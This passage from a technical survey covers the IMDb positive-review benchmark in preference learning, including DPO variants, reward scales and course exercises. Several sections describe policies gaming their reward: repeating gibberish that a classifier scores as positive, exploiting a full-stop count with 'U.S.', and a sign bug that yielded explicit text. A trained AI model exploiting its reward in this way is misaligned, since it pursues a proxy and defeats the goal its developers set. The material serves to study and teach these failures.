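The movie-review experiment changes both the loss and the training data between DPO and PPO, so it can't separate their effects. PPO keeps learning from new texts, while DPO uses a fixed set, which becomes less informative about the policy's current writing as the policy changes. Later experiments have separated these effects by running DPO's loss on fresh samples.

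*D2PO* (2024) repeatedly generated new texts, ranked them with a fixed reward model and applied the DPO loss, on four tasks with a known reward. This method beat ordinary DPO on all four tasks and generally beat PPO. Ordinary DPO beat PPO on two. The results suggest that DPO's loss is easier to optimise than PPO's, and that ordinary DPO is held back by training on fixed data.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) is closer in design to the movie-review experiment, although its task is summarisation. It compares two versions of training, both starting with pairs generated by the fine-tuned model and labelled by a reward model. One version trained for five epochs on those pairs, and the other made new pairs before each of five rounds. Fresh pairs gave clearly higher rewards and more wins against the original model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*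 (2025) likewise found that a round of DPO on fresh samples improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO. The reward model for the extra round was trained on the same human choices, so the gain required no new human data.

If fresh samples help, PPO had this advantage on movie reviews too, as well as the exact reward. It still did worse than DPO, so the most likely explanation is a problem with optimisation.

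*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyzes theoretically when each approach should do better. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, reinforcement learning can find the best available policy in cases where DPO never moves away from the reference model. Training DPO on fresh samples doesn't always fix this. A very flexible reward model can overfit, and DPO can then do better. Overfitting might help explain DPO's lead over PPO with a learned reward, but it can't explain the lead over PPO with the true reward, which involved no reward model.

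None of these papers repeats the original comparison on movie reviews with a better-tuned PPO and the true reward. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that DPO, trained on clean pairs from its own reference model, got closer to the frontier than one research group's PPO runs.

### Code and data

Rafailov and colleagues released a reference implementation that runs supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and works with any suitable model from Hugging Face. The loss takes a few lines of Python, which they print in the paper's appendix. The release does not seem to include the data or measurements for the sentiment experiment. rycolab's *ODPO*, a public extension of the code for a variant of DPO, lists among its additions sentiment data and a program for measuring reward and KL divergence. It requires users to supply a GPT-2-large already fine-tuned on IMDb.

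The RoBERTa classifier and GPT-2-large are both public, so other researchers can rebuild the experiment, though not from the original 150,000 pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) rebuilt it to study which pairs are most useful, and trained DPO on only 175 pairs at a time. It kept the models and the plot of reward against divergence. Each point in its plot is the final checkpoint of a run at one value of β, whereas the DPO paper also plots checkpoints from the middle of runs.

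## Why later papers kept the task and how their versions differ

By 2024, researchers who proposed a new way to train on preferences had to test it on chat models with billions of parameters. Several also tested theirs by training GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, mostly for practical reasons.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, a June 2026 study of preference pairs, gives the clearest reason for keeping the task. It starts with synthetic problems that fit its theory exactly, then uses the movie review task, and ends with a dialogue task that has no explicit reward, where GPT-4.1 judges the answers. On movie reviews, researchers fine-tune a real language model but still know the reward, so they can plot a reward–KL frontier.

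Another reason to keep the task is that it takes little compute. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, needed GPT-4 to judge every test except movie reviews, which a classifier scored. On four A100 graphics cards, a training run took about 30 minutes for movie reviews and about an hour and a half for summarisation. They trained each method at nine values of β, which takes about four and a half hours on movie reviews and would take more than thirteen on summarisation.

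*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the classifier to get exact preference probabilities, which human labels can't supply. It converts the classifier's probability that each text is positive into log odds, then puts the difference between two texts' log odds into the Bradley–Terry model. If one text has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, the first is preferred 86% of the time. Researchers can then check an estimate of these preferences against the true values.

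Public checkpoints also save researchers work. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) started from a GPT-2-large that someone else had fine-tuned on IMDb. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (*Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, 2026) also downloaded a model already trained with DPO, so they did not have to train their main baseline.

### Three changes to DPO in 2024

Zeng and colleagues started from the observation that during DPO training on movie reviews, the policy moved away from the reference model faster on rejected texts than on preferred ones. They measured this by computing the KL divergence between the reference model's and the policy's next-token predictions at each token of a text and adding up the results, a sum they call the sequential KL divergence.

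Their method, TDPO, adds a correction for this imbalance to the loss:

−log σ( u − α · δ )

- u is the quantity inside DPO's loss, β times the difference between the two log-ratios.
- δ is β times the sequential KL divergence on the rejected text minus that on the preferred text.
- α sets the strength of the correction.

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, u was 0.3 and the policy's implicit reward gave the wrong choice a probability of 43%. Suppose the sequential divergence is 8 nats on the rejected text and 3 on the preferred one. Then δ is 0.5, and at α = 0.5 the value inside σ falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The pair's weight in training rises from 43% to 49%, and the pair now also pushes the policy to drift less on the rejected text.

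The first version, TDPO₁, fixes α at 1 and adjusts the divergence on both texts. The second, TDPO₂, treats the divergence on the preferred text as a constant, because the first version's gradient tends to increase it. On movie reviews, TDPO₂ had the best frontier, followed by TDPO₁ and then DPO. Setting α to 1 or more in TDPO₂ made the reward hard to raise. However, Zeng and colleagues ran DPO only at β = 0.1, while Rafailov and colleagues had tried four values, so another β might have narrowed the gap between DPO and TDPO.

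*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) changes DPO to account for how much better the preferred text is. Its method, ODPO, subtracts an offset inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss, equal to the logarithm of the difference between the two texts' scores. The policy therefore has to separate the texts by a larger margin when their scores are further apart.

On this task, the formula has a side effect that depends on how they scored the texts. A text that the classifier labels positive gets 1 plus its probability of being positive, and one that it labels negative gets 1 minus its probability of being negative. Positive texts therefore score between 1.5 and 2, and negative ones between 0 and 0.5. Two texts with opposite labels differ by at least 1, so their offset is zero or more. Two texts with the same label differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is always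 negative, and the loss treats the pair as partly solved before training begins:

| Pair (invented example) | Scores | Offset | Weight at the start: ODPO | Weight at the start: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rave and complaint | 1.99 and 0.01 | 0.68 | 66% | 50% |
| Two raves | 1.99 and 1.98 | −4.6 | 1% | 50% |

ODPO thus gives almost no weight to pairs of equally positive reviews. This could explain part of its advantage, but not all of it, because ODPO also beat DPO when the offset was the plain difference, which is never negative. With the logarithm, ODPO reached an average probability of "positive" of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, while with the plain difference it needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same probability.

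Amini and colleagues trained on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, with 28 measurements per method at each size. They then calculated ODPO's share of the points on the Pareto front, which are those for which no other point has both a higher reward and a lower divergence. The shares were 100%, 66% and 100%. These shares show which method leads but not by how much, and 66% could mean as little as two points out of three.

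Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 design the loss. It wrote about 100 loss functions in code, and the researchers used each valid one to train a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They gave GPT-4 the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, before it proposed the next loss. They used the movie review task only after this search, as one of three tests.

The loss they selected, DiscoPOP, blends DPO's loss with an exponential one. With z for β times the difference between the log-ratios, it is

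( 1 − σ(z / 0.05) ) · log( 1 + e⁻ᶻ ) + σ(z / 0.05) · e⁻ᶻ

A few values of this formula reveal an odd shape:

| z | −0.12 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.580 |
| DiscoPOP loss | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.785 |

Training starts at z = 0. DPO's loss falls from there as the policy moves towards the preferred text. DiscoPOP's loss first rises in that direction, and it falls in the opposite direction until it reaches a local minimum near z = −0.12. For positive z, the loss is lower than at that minimum only once z reaches about 0.24, which requires a difference between the log-ratios of 4.8 nats at β = 0.05 and 24 nats at β = 0.01.

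On movie reviews, DiscoPOP scored slightly above DPO at β = 0.05 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, training got stuck and the model wrote mostly negative reviews, with an average reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect training was caught in the dip. At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and the model then produced invalid numbers instead of text. The search had used only β = 0.05, so GPT-4 got no feedback on other values.

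In the sweep, both DPO and DiscoPOP drifted further from the reference model and earned less reward at β = 0.5 and 1 than at small values of β, although a larger β is supposed to reduce drift.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later papers used the task to study other parts of preference training. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) studies groups of people with different preferences. In its version of the task, a majority cares only about brevity, while a minority gives positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. Suppose one review scores 0.9 for sentiment and 0.2 for brevity, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. The majority prefers the second review, but the minority prefers the first, rating it 0.69 and the second 0.48. The experimenters know both groups' true scores and can set the minority's share of the data, for example to 1% or 20%. With human labellers, they would not know the true scores or the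 size of each group.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* asks how to spend a small labelling budget. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy's shortfall from the best one is governed by

tr( I · Σ⁺ ) / n

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I describes how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects its behaviour. Σ describes how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction, and Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ, leaving out directions that no comparison can give information about.

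For example, suppose there are two directions, errors in the first count four times as much as errors in the second, and each pair informs only one of them. If a share w of the labels goes to the first, the trace is 4/w + 1/(1 − w). An even split gives 10. The minimum is 9, at w = 2/3, so the first direction should get twice as many labels as the second, rather than four times as many.

On movie reviews, the paper tests this rule in two ways. In the first test, GPT-2-large writes two continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule selects 175 of these pairs. In the second, it writes eight continuations for each of 175 prompts, and the rule selects one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. Both selections gave a better frontier than their baselines, which were the first 175 pairs in the first test and two arbitrary continuations per prompt in the second. These baselines are weak,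 so the results show that selection helps but not that this rule is the best.

Zhang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged. To find which attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information between tokens) affect sentiment, they first switched off 160 heads one at a time and measured how the sentiment of the generated reviews changed over 300 prompts. The average effect was reliably more positive reviews for 52 heads and reliably more negative reviews for none.

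They then trained a vector of 64 numbers for each of the four selected heads and added it to the head's output during generation. The training used 1,024 preference pairs and a loss similar to DPO's. This version adjusts 256 numbers, compared with 774 million for ordinary DPO on GPT-2-large. Multiplying the vectors by factors from 0.1 to 1 also produces a reward–KL curve without further training.

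The curve reached the same reward as the downloaded DPO model with about 9% less divergence per token, 0.0166 nats compared with 0.0183. But the baseline is a single checkpoint, and DPO with another β or an earlier checkpoint might lie above the curve. Near that reward, the vectors also produced slightly shorter reviews, averaging 212 to 215 tokens compared with DPO's 230.

### One name for several experiments

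Most of these papers call their experiment IMDb or controlled sentiment generation, but their settings differ. The table compares several versions, and a dash marks a setting omitted here. SiEBERT is the public RoBERTa-large classifier that Rafailov and colleagues used.

| Version | Base model | Classifier | Prompt, tokens | Output, tokens | Reward scale | KL measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
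| Hugging Face notebook | GPT-2, 124M | distilbert-imdb | 2–7 | 4–15 | Logit | Whole text |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | GPT-2 | Another DistilBERT | Up to 64 | 48 | 0 to 1 | Per token |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large | SiEBERT | 2–8 | — | Probability | Whole text |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-2-large | Their own | — | Up to 512 | Log odds | Whole text |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-2-large | SiEBERT | Review opening | — | Classifier score | Whole text |
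| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2-large | distilbert-imdb | Review opening | — | Probability | Estimated from samples |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M | SiEBERT | 2–8 | Up to 60 | Apparently probability | Average of ten generations |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2-large | SiEBERT | 2–8 | Up to 256 | P(positive) − P(negative) | Per token in one plot, whole text in another |

The different reward scales are enough to prevent direct comparison of rewards between papers. A review with a 90% probability of being positive has a reward of 0.9 as a probability, 0.8 as a difference between probabilities and about 2.2 as log odds. A reward of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an 80% probability of being positive in Amini and colleagues' paper but 90% in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

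Readers can convert a single review's score between probability and log odds, but they can't convert an average over several reviews. If two reviews both score 75%, their average log odds is 1.1. If one scores 99.9% and the other 50%, the average probability is almost the same, but the average log odds is about 3.5.

KL figures are just as easy to misread, because some are given per token and others as totals. The DPO model's 0.0183 nats per token comes to roughly 4.2 nats over 230 tokens. That total still isn't comparable to the notebook's target of 6 nats, which applies to about ten tokens.

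Later papers reused some settings from earlier work. The notebook and the DPO paper both use prompts of 2 to 8 tokens. Lu and colleagues took this range, along with a public set of preference pairs, from Zhou and colleagues' work on using small language models to guide larger ones. Zhang and colleagues still used it in September 2026. None of these papers gives a reason for the range, which probably comes from a default in a tutorial.

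Some later papers also paired the two classifiers with different models from the ones they had first scored. Amini and colleagues followed the DPO set-up with GPT-2-large but scored the texts with the notebook's distilbert-imdb, which Rafailov and colleagues had rejected. Lu and colleagues combined the notebook's small GPT-2 with the classifier from the DPO paper. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses distilbert-imdb, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* uses SiEBERT.

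The choice of classifier can change which method wins. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) used several classifiers to score systems that steer the sentiment of generated text. GeDi scored higher than Prior CTG with DistilBERT and T5, but lower with DeBERTa. A method that leads by a small margin on one version of the movie-review task could therefore trail on another just because the two versions use different classifiers.

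Preference labels also differ. In the DPO paper, the higher-scoring text always wins its pair, while *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* computes Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the higher-scoring text sometimes loses.

### Does a gain on movie reviews carry over?

A common objection to the task is that a gain with a small model, short texts and a simple reward predicts little about larger models and harder goals. Five of these papers tested their methods on both kinds of task:

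| Method and baseline | Movie reviews | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TDPO₂ and DPO (Zeng and colleagues) | Better frontier | Dialogue: 67.3% accuracy, DPO 59.4% |
| ODPO and DPO (Amini and colleagues) | 66% to 100% of the Pareto front | Summaries: 48% to 62% of direct comparisons won |
| DiscoPOP and DPO (Lu and colleagues) | Slightly higher reward at two values of β | Chat: 14.8% wins over GPT-4, DPO 12.8%. Summaries: 87.6% wins over human-preferred ones, DPO 88.3% |
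| Selected and arbitrary pairs (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*) | Better frontier | Dialogue: more wins at every temperature tried |
| Trained vectors and DPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Same reward at 9% less divergence | Summaries with GPT-J: 61.7% wins over human ones, DPO 62.1% |

The new method did better on movie reviews in all five papers, but the results on harder tasks range from a clear gain to none. ODPO's direct comparisons used 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, so each win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, and only the 62% win rate is clearly above half. A test that every published method passes is little help in predicting which ones will work elsewhere. Selective publication probably adds to this problem, because researchers have little reason to write up a method that fails even on the easy task.

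The clearest case against relying on the task comes from the other baselines that Zhang and colleagues tried. BiPO and LoReFT also steer a model by changing its internal activity, and on movie reviews neither reached the DPO model's reward at any setting tested. The researchers then compared the same methods on ConFiQA, where a model has to answer from a supplied text even if the text contradicts what it learned in training. With Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the order was reversed:

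| ConFiQA, Qwen2-7B | Output contains the right answer | Output is exactly the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 89.9% | 77.3% |
| BiPO | 84.9% | 75.2% |
| Trained vectors, active throughout | 83.0% | 16.3% |
| DPO | 79.3% | 3.9% |

Anyone who chose a method based on the movie-review plot would have picked one of the two that do worse on this task. Some of the gap in the last column comes from formatting, since a correct answer with a few extra words counts as a failure, but the methods rank in the same order in the first column.

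Results also transfer poorly between larger tests. Of the loss functions that GPT-4 wrote for Lu and colleagues, the one with the highest MT-Bench score beat DPO on that benchmark but lost to it on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark. After a correction for length, the model trained with that loss won 11.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, while the model trained with DPO won 12.8%. Both benchmarks tested the same 7-billion-parameter models, so model size can't explain the change in order.

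Defenders of the task can reply that it isolates optimisation. The reward is exact and the drift is measurable, so researchers can ask how much room for improvement is left. ODPO's result of 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 is an example. Suppose half of the reference model's reviews are clearly positive, the rest are clearly negative, and the divergence covers the whole text in nats. The cheapest way to make 80% of them positive then costs

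0.8 · log( 0.8 / 0.5 ) + 0.2 · log( 0.2 / 0.5 ) ≈ 0.19 nats

On these assumptions, ODPO drifted about twice as far as necessary, and the version with the plain difference drifted about five times as far as necessary. Researchers can't make this calculation for a chat model judged by GPT-4, because they know neither the true reward nor its distribution over the reference model's answers.

DiscoPOP's failure at β = 0.01 supports the same reply. A loss that pushes a model in the wrong direction makes it write negative reviews, which a classifier detects immediately, and short runs made it practical to try nine values of β. The chat and summarisation experiments kept β at 0.05, so they could not have revealed the failure.

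Some researchers have answered the part of the objection about model size by running the task on larger models. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* uses GPT-Neo-125M and Qwen2.5-7B instead of GPT-2, and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to repeat their test of how to choose attention heads. The reward in both is still a sentiment score from one classifier, so a larger model does not make the goal any harder.

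## Course exercises built on the task

The task suits courses as well as research because the model is small and the reward takes very little compute. Students write the reinforcement learning update themselves in some exercises, while in others they supply a reward and let a library handle the rest of the training.

*Homework 2* is from a course on training language models with reinforcement learning, probably in 2023, since its deadline is Saturday 23 December. *Using RL to Finetune a Language Model* (Bereyhi, 2025) is a group project for graduate students at the University of Toronto. ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for AI safety research, has a chapter in which students build an RLHF trainer for GPT-2. *PPO and RLHF*, by arena-in-12-weeks, is an independent guide to part of that chapter.

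The research group CarperAI publishes a positive-review example with its training library, trlX. Tsvilodub's *Sheet 4.1 Supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning* has students try out the classifier and then read Hugging Face's PPO code. Babcock and Bali (2025) use Hugging Face's TRL library to train a model on IMDb in their Packt textbook, *Generative AI with Python and PyTorch*, and call this a "toy use-case".

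| Exercise | Students write | Supplied | Reward | Failure provoked on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homework 2* | The update rule and the reward calculation | gpt2-imdb, distilbert-imdb, the generation loop | Probability of "positive" | No, though there is no KL penalty |
| Bereyhi | PPO, a supervised baseline, a modified reward | Nothing beyond public models | Each group's choice | No, but groups must run ablations |
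| arena-in-12-weeks | PPO and the trainer | Notebooks with tests, GPT-2 | Number of full stops | Optional run without the KL penalty |
| trlX | A reward function | Everything else | Classifier's score for "positive" | No |
| Tsvilodub | Test sentences | distilbert-imdb and finished PPO code | Classifier's score | No |

### Writing the update by hand

Students in *Homework 2* implement REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It treats the whole continuation y as a single action and changes the weights θ like this:

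θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here R is the reward, α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. Students add up the log probabilities of the continuation's tokens and multiply the sum by the reward. They then reverse the sign, because PyTorch's optimizers minimise. The prompts have up to 64 tokens and the continuations 48, as in the RL4LMs benchmark.

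The reward is a probability, so it is never negative, and each update makes every text the policy sampled more likely. If two continuations score 0.9 and 0.8, the update pushes both up almost equally and favours the better one only slightly. Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 changes the weights on the two updates to +0.05 and −0.05, which removes most of the noise. The homework mentions a baseline as an option.

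Students also plot the loss and the average reward, and both curves are easy to misread. Suppose the policy's log probability averages −3 per token. A 48-token continuation then has a log probability of −144, and at a reward of 0.4 the loss is about 58. If the reward rises to 0.9 while the text stays equally varied, the loss rises to about 130, although training is going well. If the policy instead collapses onto one text with a probability close to 1, that text's log probability and the loss both go to zero. The reward curve is more useful but very noisy, because each batch has only four texts. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 across texts, a batch average has a standard error of 0.2, and averaging over 100 batches reduces it to 0.02.

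Students choose the learning rate, and it is the only limit on how far the model drifts from the original GPT-2, because the supplied loop has no reference model or KL penalty. But a rate that looks safe may do very little. The code stores GPT-2's weights in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values around 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. Adam's early steps change each weight by roughly the learning rate. At the notebook's rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.1 would round back to its old value, so a student could write the correct loss and see little improvement.

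The supplied loop also runs longer than the instructions suggest. The instructions mention half of the training reviews, and the program prints 3,125 as the number of steps, but the loop doesn't stop until it has gone through all 25,000 reviews in 6,250 steps.

In the next exercise, students test the trained model on three language tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, including yes/no questions about a passage. This is a rare check on abilities that the reward doesn't measure. To learn whether reinforcement learning damaged those abilities, students would also have to test the starting model, gpt2-imdb, but the instructions suggest this only as a fallback for students whose own model failed.

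### What building PPO adds

Readers of *PPO and RLHF* first write PPO for CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They then apply the same algorithm to GPT-2, using three versions of the policy: the current one being trained, a recent snapshot that generated the batch, and a frozen reference model that the trained policy is kept close to throughout the run.

arena-in-12-weeks illustrates the value function with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 before three tokens and a final reward of 2.0. Each token's advantage is the next prediction minus the current one, with the actual reward used for the last token, so the advantages are +0.3, −0.1 and +1.6. With the notebook's λ of 0.95 and no KL penalty, they would be about 1.65, 1.42 and 1.6. With the one-step formula, earlier tokens get credit for a surprising result only after the value function has learned to predict it.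 A student who copies one formula into the other program can therefore get quite different training behaviour without a coding error.

The two programs also compute the penalty differently. The ARENA-style trainer computes the exact KL divergence at each position from both full distributions, while the notebook estimates it from only the token that the policy drew. If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the trainer gets 0.22 nats and the notebook gets either −0.47 or +0.92. The notebook's estimates average to 0.22, but a single one can be far off.

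The companion's core exercise uses the number of full stops as its reward, which a student can check by counting. Readers finish the core exercise before reaching ARENA's sentiment reward. arena-in-12-weeks describes how a policy learns to exploit the full-stop reward with "U.S.", version numbers such as "Python 2.7.12" and very short sentences. An optional comparison repeats the run without the KL penalty, and readers look at the text as well as the reward and the divergence.

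In Toronto, Bereyhi leaves more of the design to the students. Each group has to change the basic reward, for example by combining several signals or adding rules about wording, and measure the diversity and fluency of the output. The suggested ablations include removing the entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. The brief does not mention a KL penalty, and an entropy bonus is a poor substitute. It can slow collapse, but it does not keep the text sensible, because entropy is highest, at about 10.8 nats per token, when GPT-2 picks tokens uniformly at random from its whole vocabulary.

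### What a library trainer hides

With trlX, students write a function that scores each text and pass that function to a single training command. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* shows the sentiment version, which trains GPT-2 with a function that returns the classifier's score for "positive". CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* demonstrates the same command with a function that counts the word "cats".

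The short code lets students compare different kinds of training much faster than they could with hand-written code. trlX's documentation describes three versions of the positive-review example. PPO generates new reviews and learns from the classifier's scores. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) learns only from existing IMDb reviews, with a reward of 1 for positive ones and 0 for negative ones. The supervised version imitates only the positive reviews. A student who runs all three can see what generating new text adds.

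A student who uses trlX doesn't see how it distributes the reward over tokens, estimates advantages or computes the penalty. The instructions for *Homework 2* give this as the reason for spelling out many steps by hand. Neither trlX users nor most students writing PPO themselves would think to check the version of Adam, which mattered in the replication by Huang, Liu and von Werra.

When students write the code by hand and the reward stays flat, they can't easily tell a bug from a bad setting, and they have no trustworthy curve to compare with. A sensible order is to write the update first and then run a library trainer with the same models and settings.

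Either way, students receive a finished classifier, so they never collect human choices or train a reward model. Tsvilodub partly makes up for this by having students score sentences of their own before they read the PPO code. The example output in *Homework 2* shows why this is worthwhile. The classifier gives a clearly negative review of *I Am Curious (Yellow)* a 24% probability of being positive, while most readers would be more certain that it is negative.

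### Four steps that make the task instructive

Students can learn more from a few matched runs than from one successful run. The series below takes three training runs of about 20,000 responses each, or about six hours in total on one graphics card at the notebook's speed. All three start from gpt2-imdb and use distilbert-imdb's probability of "positive" as the reward. They should also share the same prompts, random seed, sampling settings, text length, batch size, number of updates and definitions of the logged quantities, which arena-in-12-weeks lists as things to hold fixed in its comparison with full stops. The adaptive controller should be off so that β stays where the student sets it.

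| Step | Change | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard run | β = 0.2 | Reward rises from about 0.37 to 0.98, at a divergence of 0.9 nats or more | Reward: Ahsan's run. Divergence: calculated |
| 2. No penalty | β = 0 | Reward is at least as high, divergence keeps rising, and outputs become less varied | Less variety: the RL4LMs experiments. The rest: conjecture for so short a run |
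| 3. High β | β = 1 | Reward reaches about 0.6 at most, at a divergence of about 0.1 nats | Calculated, with no reported run |
| 4. Second classifier | Score the texts from all three runs again | Gains are smaller than on the first classifier, and the shortfall is largest at β = 0 | Conjecture |

The figures for step 3 come from the formula for the best policy. Suppose 37% of the starting model's continuations score 1 and the rest score 0. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of the positive ones by e, which raises their share to 61.5%. If many texts start with scores in between, the reward rises less. A reward far above 0.6 would suggest that the program isn't applying the penalty as intended. One common cause is averaging the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, which makes β = 1 act like 0.1 on ten-token texts.

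For each run, students should log the following:

- **Reward.** Record the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. In Ahsan's evaluation, published on Hugging Face, the highest score hardly moved, from 0.994 to 0.996, so training mostly got rid of low-scoring texts.
- **KL divergence.** Add it up over each continuation, and average over continuations. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists it as "objective/kl" in the current trainer's log, where "eps" means episodes per second and not PPO's clipping width.
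- **Share of distinct outputs.** Generate several hundred continuations of equal length, remove the openings and divide the number of different continuations by the total. Leaving the openings in would make identical continuations look different. If the policy writes one continuation half the time and never repeats the others, 100 samples give a share of about 51%. Distinct-2 helps to catch near-copies, which this count misses.
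- **Ten samples.** Pick them at random before looking at the scores. Ten are enough to notice a common fault, but a fault in one text out of ten escapes them 35% of the time.

Students have to decide what counts as success before reading the samples, because people can use the same reward with different goals in mind. According to the instructions for *Homework 2*, a continuation should be positive even if the opening is negative. Ahsan uses the same reward, but when his model does this and produces a self-contradictory review, he calls it reward hacking.

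If the texts from step 2 look normal, students can repeat that step with the logit as the reward. The logit has no upper limit, so odd wording should become more common, though no published run confirms this for the short setting.

SiEBERT, the larger classifier from the DPO experiments, is a convenient choice for step 4. It must play no part in training or in choosing when to stop. Students should also use it to score the starting model's texts and compare how much each classifier's score rises, because one classifier may give the same ordinary reviews higher scores than the other does.

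### What instructors expect from the task

Instructors make modest claims for these exercises. Bereyhi writes that the goal is to show how PPO shapes text under a reward, "not to train a high-performing LM". He restricts the project to small models, short texts and a few thousand updates because full RLHF needs far more computing power. Tsvilodub points out that developers usually apply RLHF to models with at least a billion parameters, since fine-tuning can't easily repair a weak starting model. Ahsan, writing as a student, recommends his model for learning about PPO and reward optimisation but advises against using it for chat or following instructions. None reports how much students learned.

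### Current exercises and their replacements

Recent courses still used the task. Bereyhi set his project in autumn 2025, and Tsvilodub's sheet was online in January 2026 with the same classifier. Babcock and Bali's textbook appeared in March 2025, a few months after Hugging Face replaced the trainer that the original notebook needs, so readers have to check which version of TRL the book's code requires. trlX offers PPO and ILQL but doesn't list DPO or GRPO among its reinforcement learning algorithms.

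Other courses teach preference training with different models and goals. In spring 2025, Stanford students could do an optional exercise from *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (CS336 Staff, 2025), in which they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on instructions and then trained it on preference pairs with DPO. A 2025 homework from National Taiwan University also uses DPO as its main method and covers the disadvantages of RLHF in a reading exercise.

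Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* (the version online in March 2026) have students implement supervised fine-tuning, DPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO generates several answers to one prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the baseline for the first is about 0.37 and its advantage is about 0.53. RLOO is the *Homework 2* update with a baseline that needs no value function, so students who have done that exercise already know most of the algorithm.

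The third assignment in Stanford's *CS 234*, which was online in February 2026, teaches RLHF and DPO on a simulated robot instead of text. Students compare both methods with imitation learning.

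## Repetitive and collapsed outputs seen in the task

### Training without a KL penalty

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained one policy on their mock sentiment task with no KL penalty (β = 0) and another with an entropy bonus instead of the penalty. They printed two continuations from each policy for each of three passages of fiction. The table shows the first of each pair.

| Passage | No penalty | Entropy bonus |
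|---|---|---|
| A woman reflects on why she loves a man | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" | "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly" |
| Palmer argues with someone about their clothes | The same string | "initially relativelyprisingly instantlyprisingly Liam Liam! Love this ride instantly" |
| Someone hopes a man was not on an aircraft that exploded | The same string | "prisinglyprisingly instantly Liam instantly overwhelmingly! Love this ride instantly tightly" |

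Without a penalty, all six continuations are the same string, so the policy's output no longer depends on the passage. This roughly matches the optimal policy at β = 0, which puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. That text could differ between passages, because the classifier's input includes the passage, but a single string that scores well everywhere is easier for a policy to learn.

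With the entropy bonus, the six continuations differ, but they are still gibberish and all contain "Love this ride instantly". The fragment "prisingly" is the end of "surprisingly" and is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Ziegler and colleagues set the target for the bonus at 30 nats. If that figure covers the whole continuation, the policy has as much variety as a choice among e³⁰, or about ten trillion, equally likely texts.

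Both policies averaged about +8.0 in log odds, or a 99.97% probability of being positive. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, where "love this" and "easily" are common in praise, but it had presumably seen nothing like these strings.

The entropy bonus is only one of the two parts of the KL penalty. With H(π) for the entropy of the policy's continuations,

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = −H(π) − E[ log π_ref(y|x) ]

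The penalty therefore rewards both entropy and text that is likely under the reference model, while the bonus rewards only entropy.

To see how much the missing part matters, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to each of the roughly eleven tokens in the repeated string. A policy that always writes this string has a divergence of 11 · log 10,000, or about 101 nats. At β = 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's released code, the penalty would be about 15, nearly twice the string's score of 8. Ordinary text with a score of zero and no divergence would then have a higher reward after the penalty.

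### A sign error that left the text fluent

Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug in OpenAI's human-label experiments reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy then generated fluent text of the kind labellers rated worst. In the sentiment task, this was sexually explicit text, because labellers had been instructed to rate it low.

The description is confusing at first, because reversing a penalty sounds like a way to encourage drift. It makes sense if "the reward" means the total that PPO maximises, with the penalty already included. Reversing that total turns the penalty into a bonus, and reversing the penalty a second time restores it:

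| What is reversed | What PPO maximises | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − β · KL | Fluent text that labellers like |
| The total | −r + β · KL | Gibberish |
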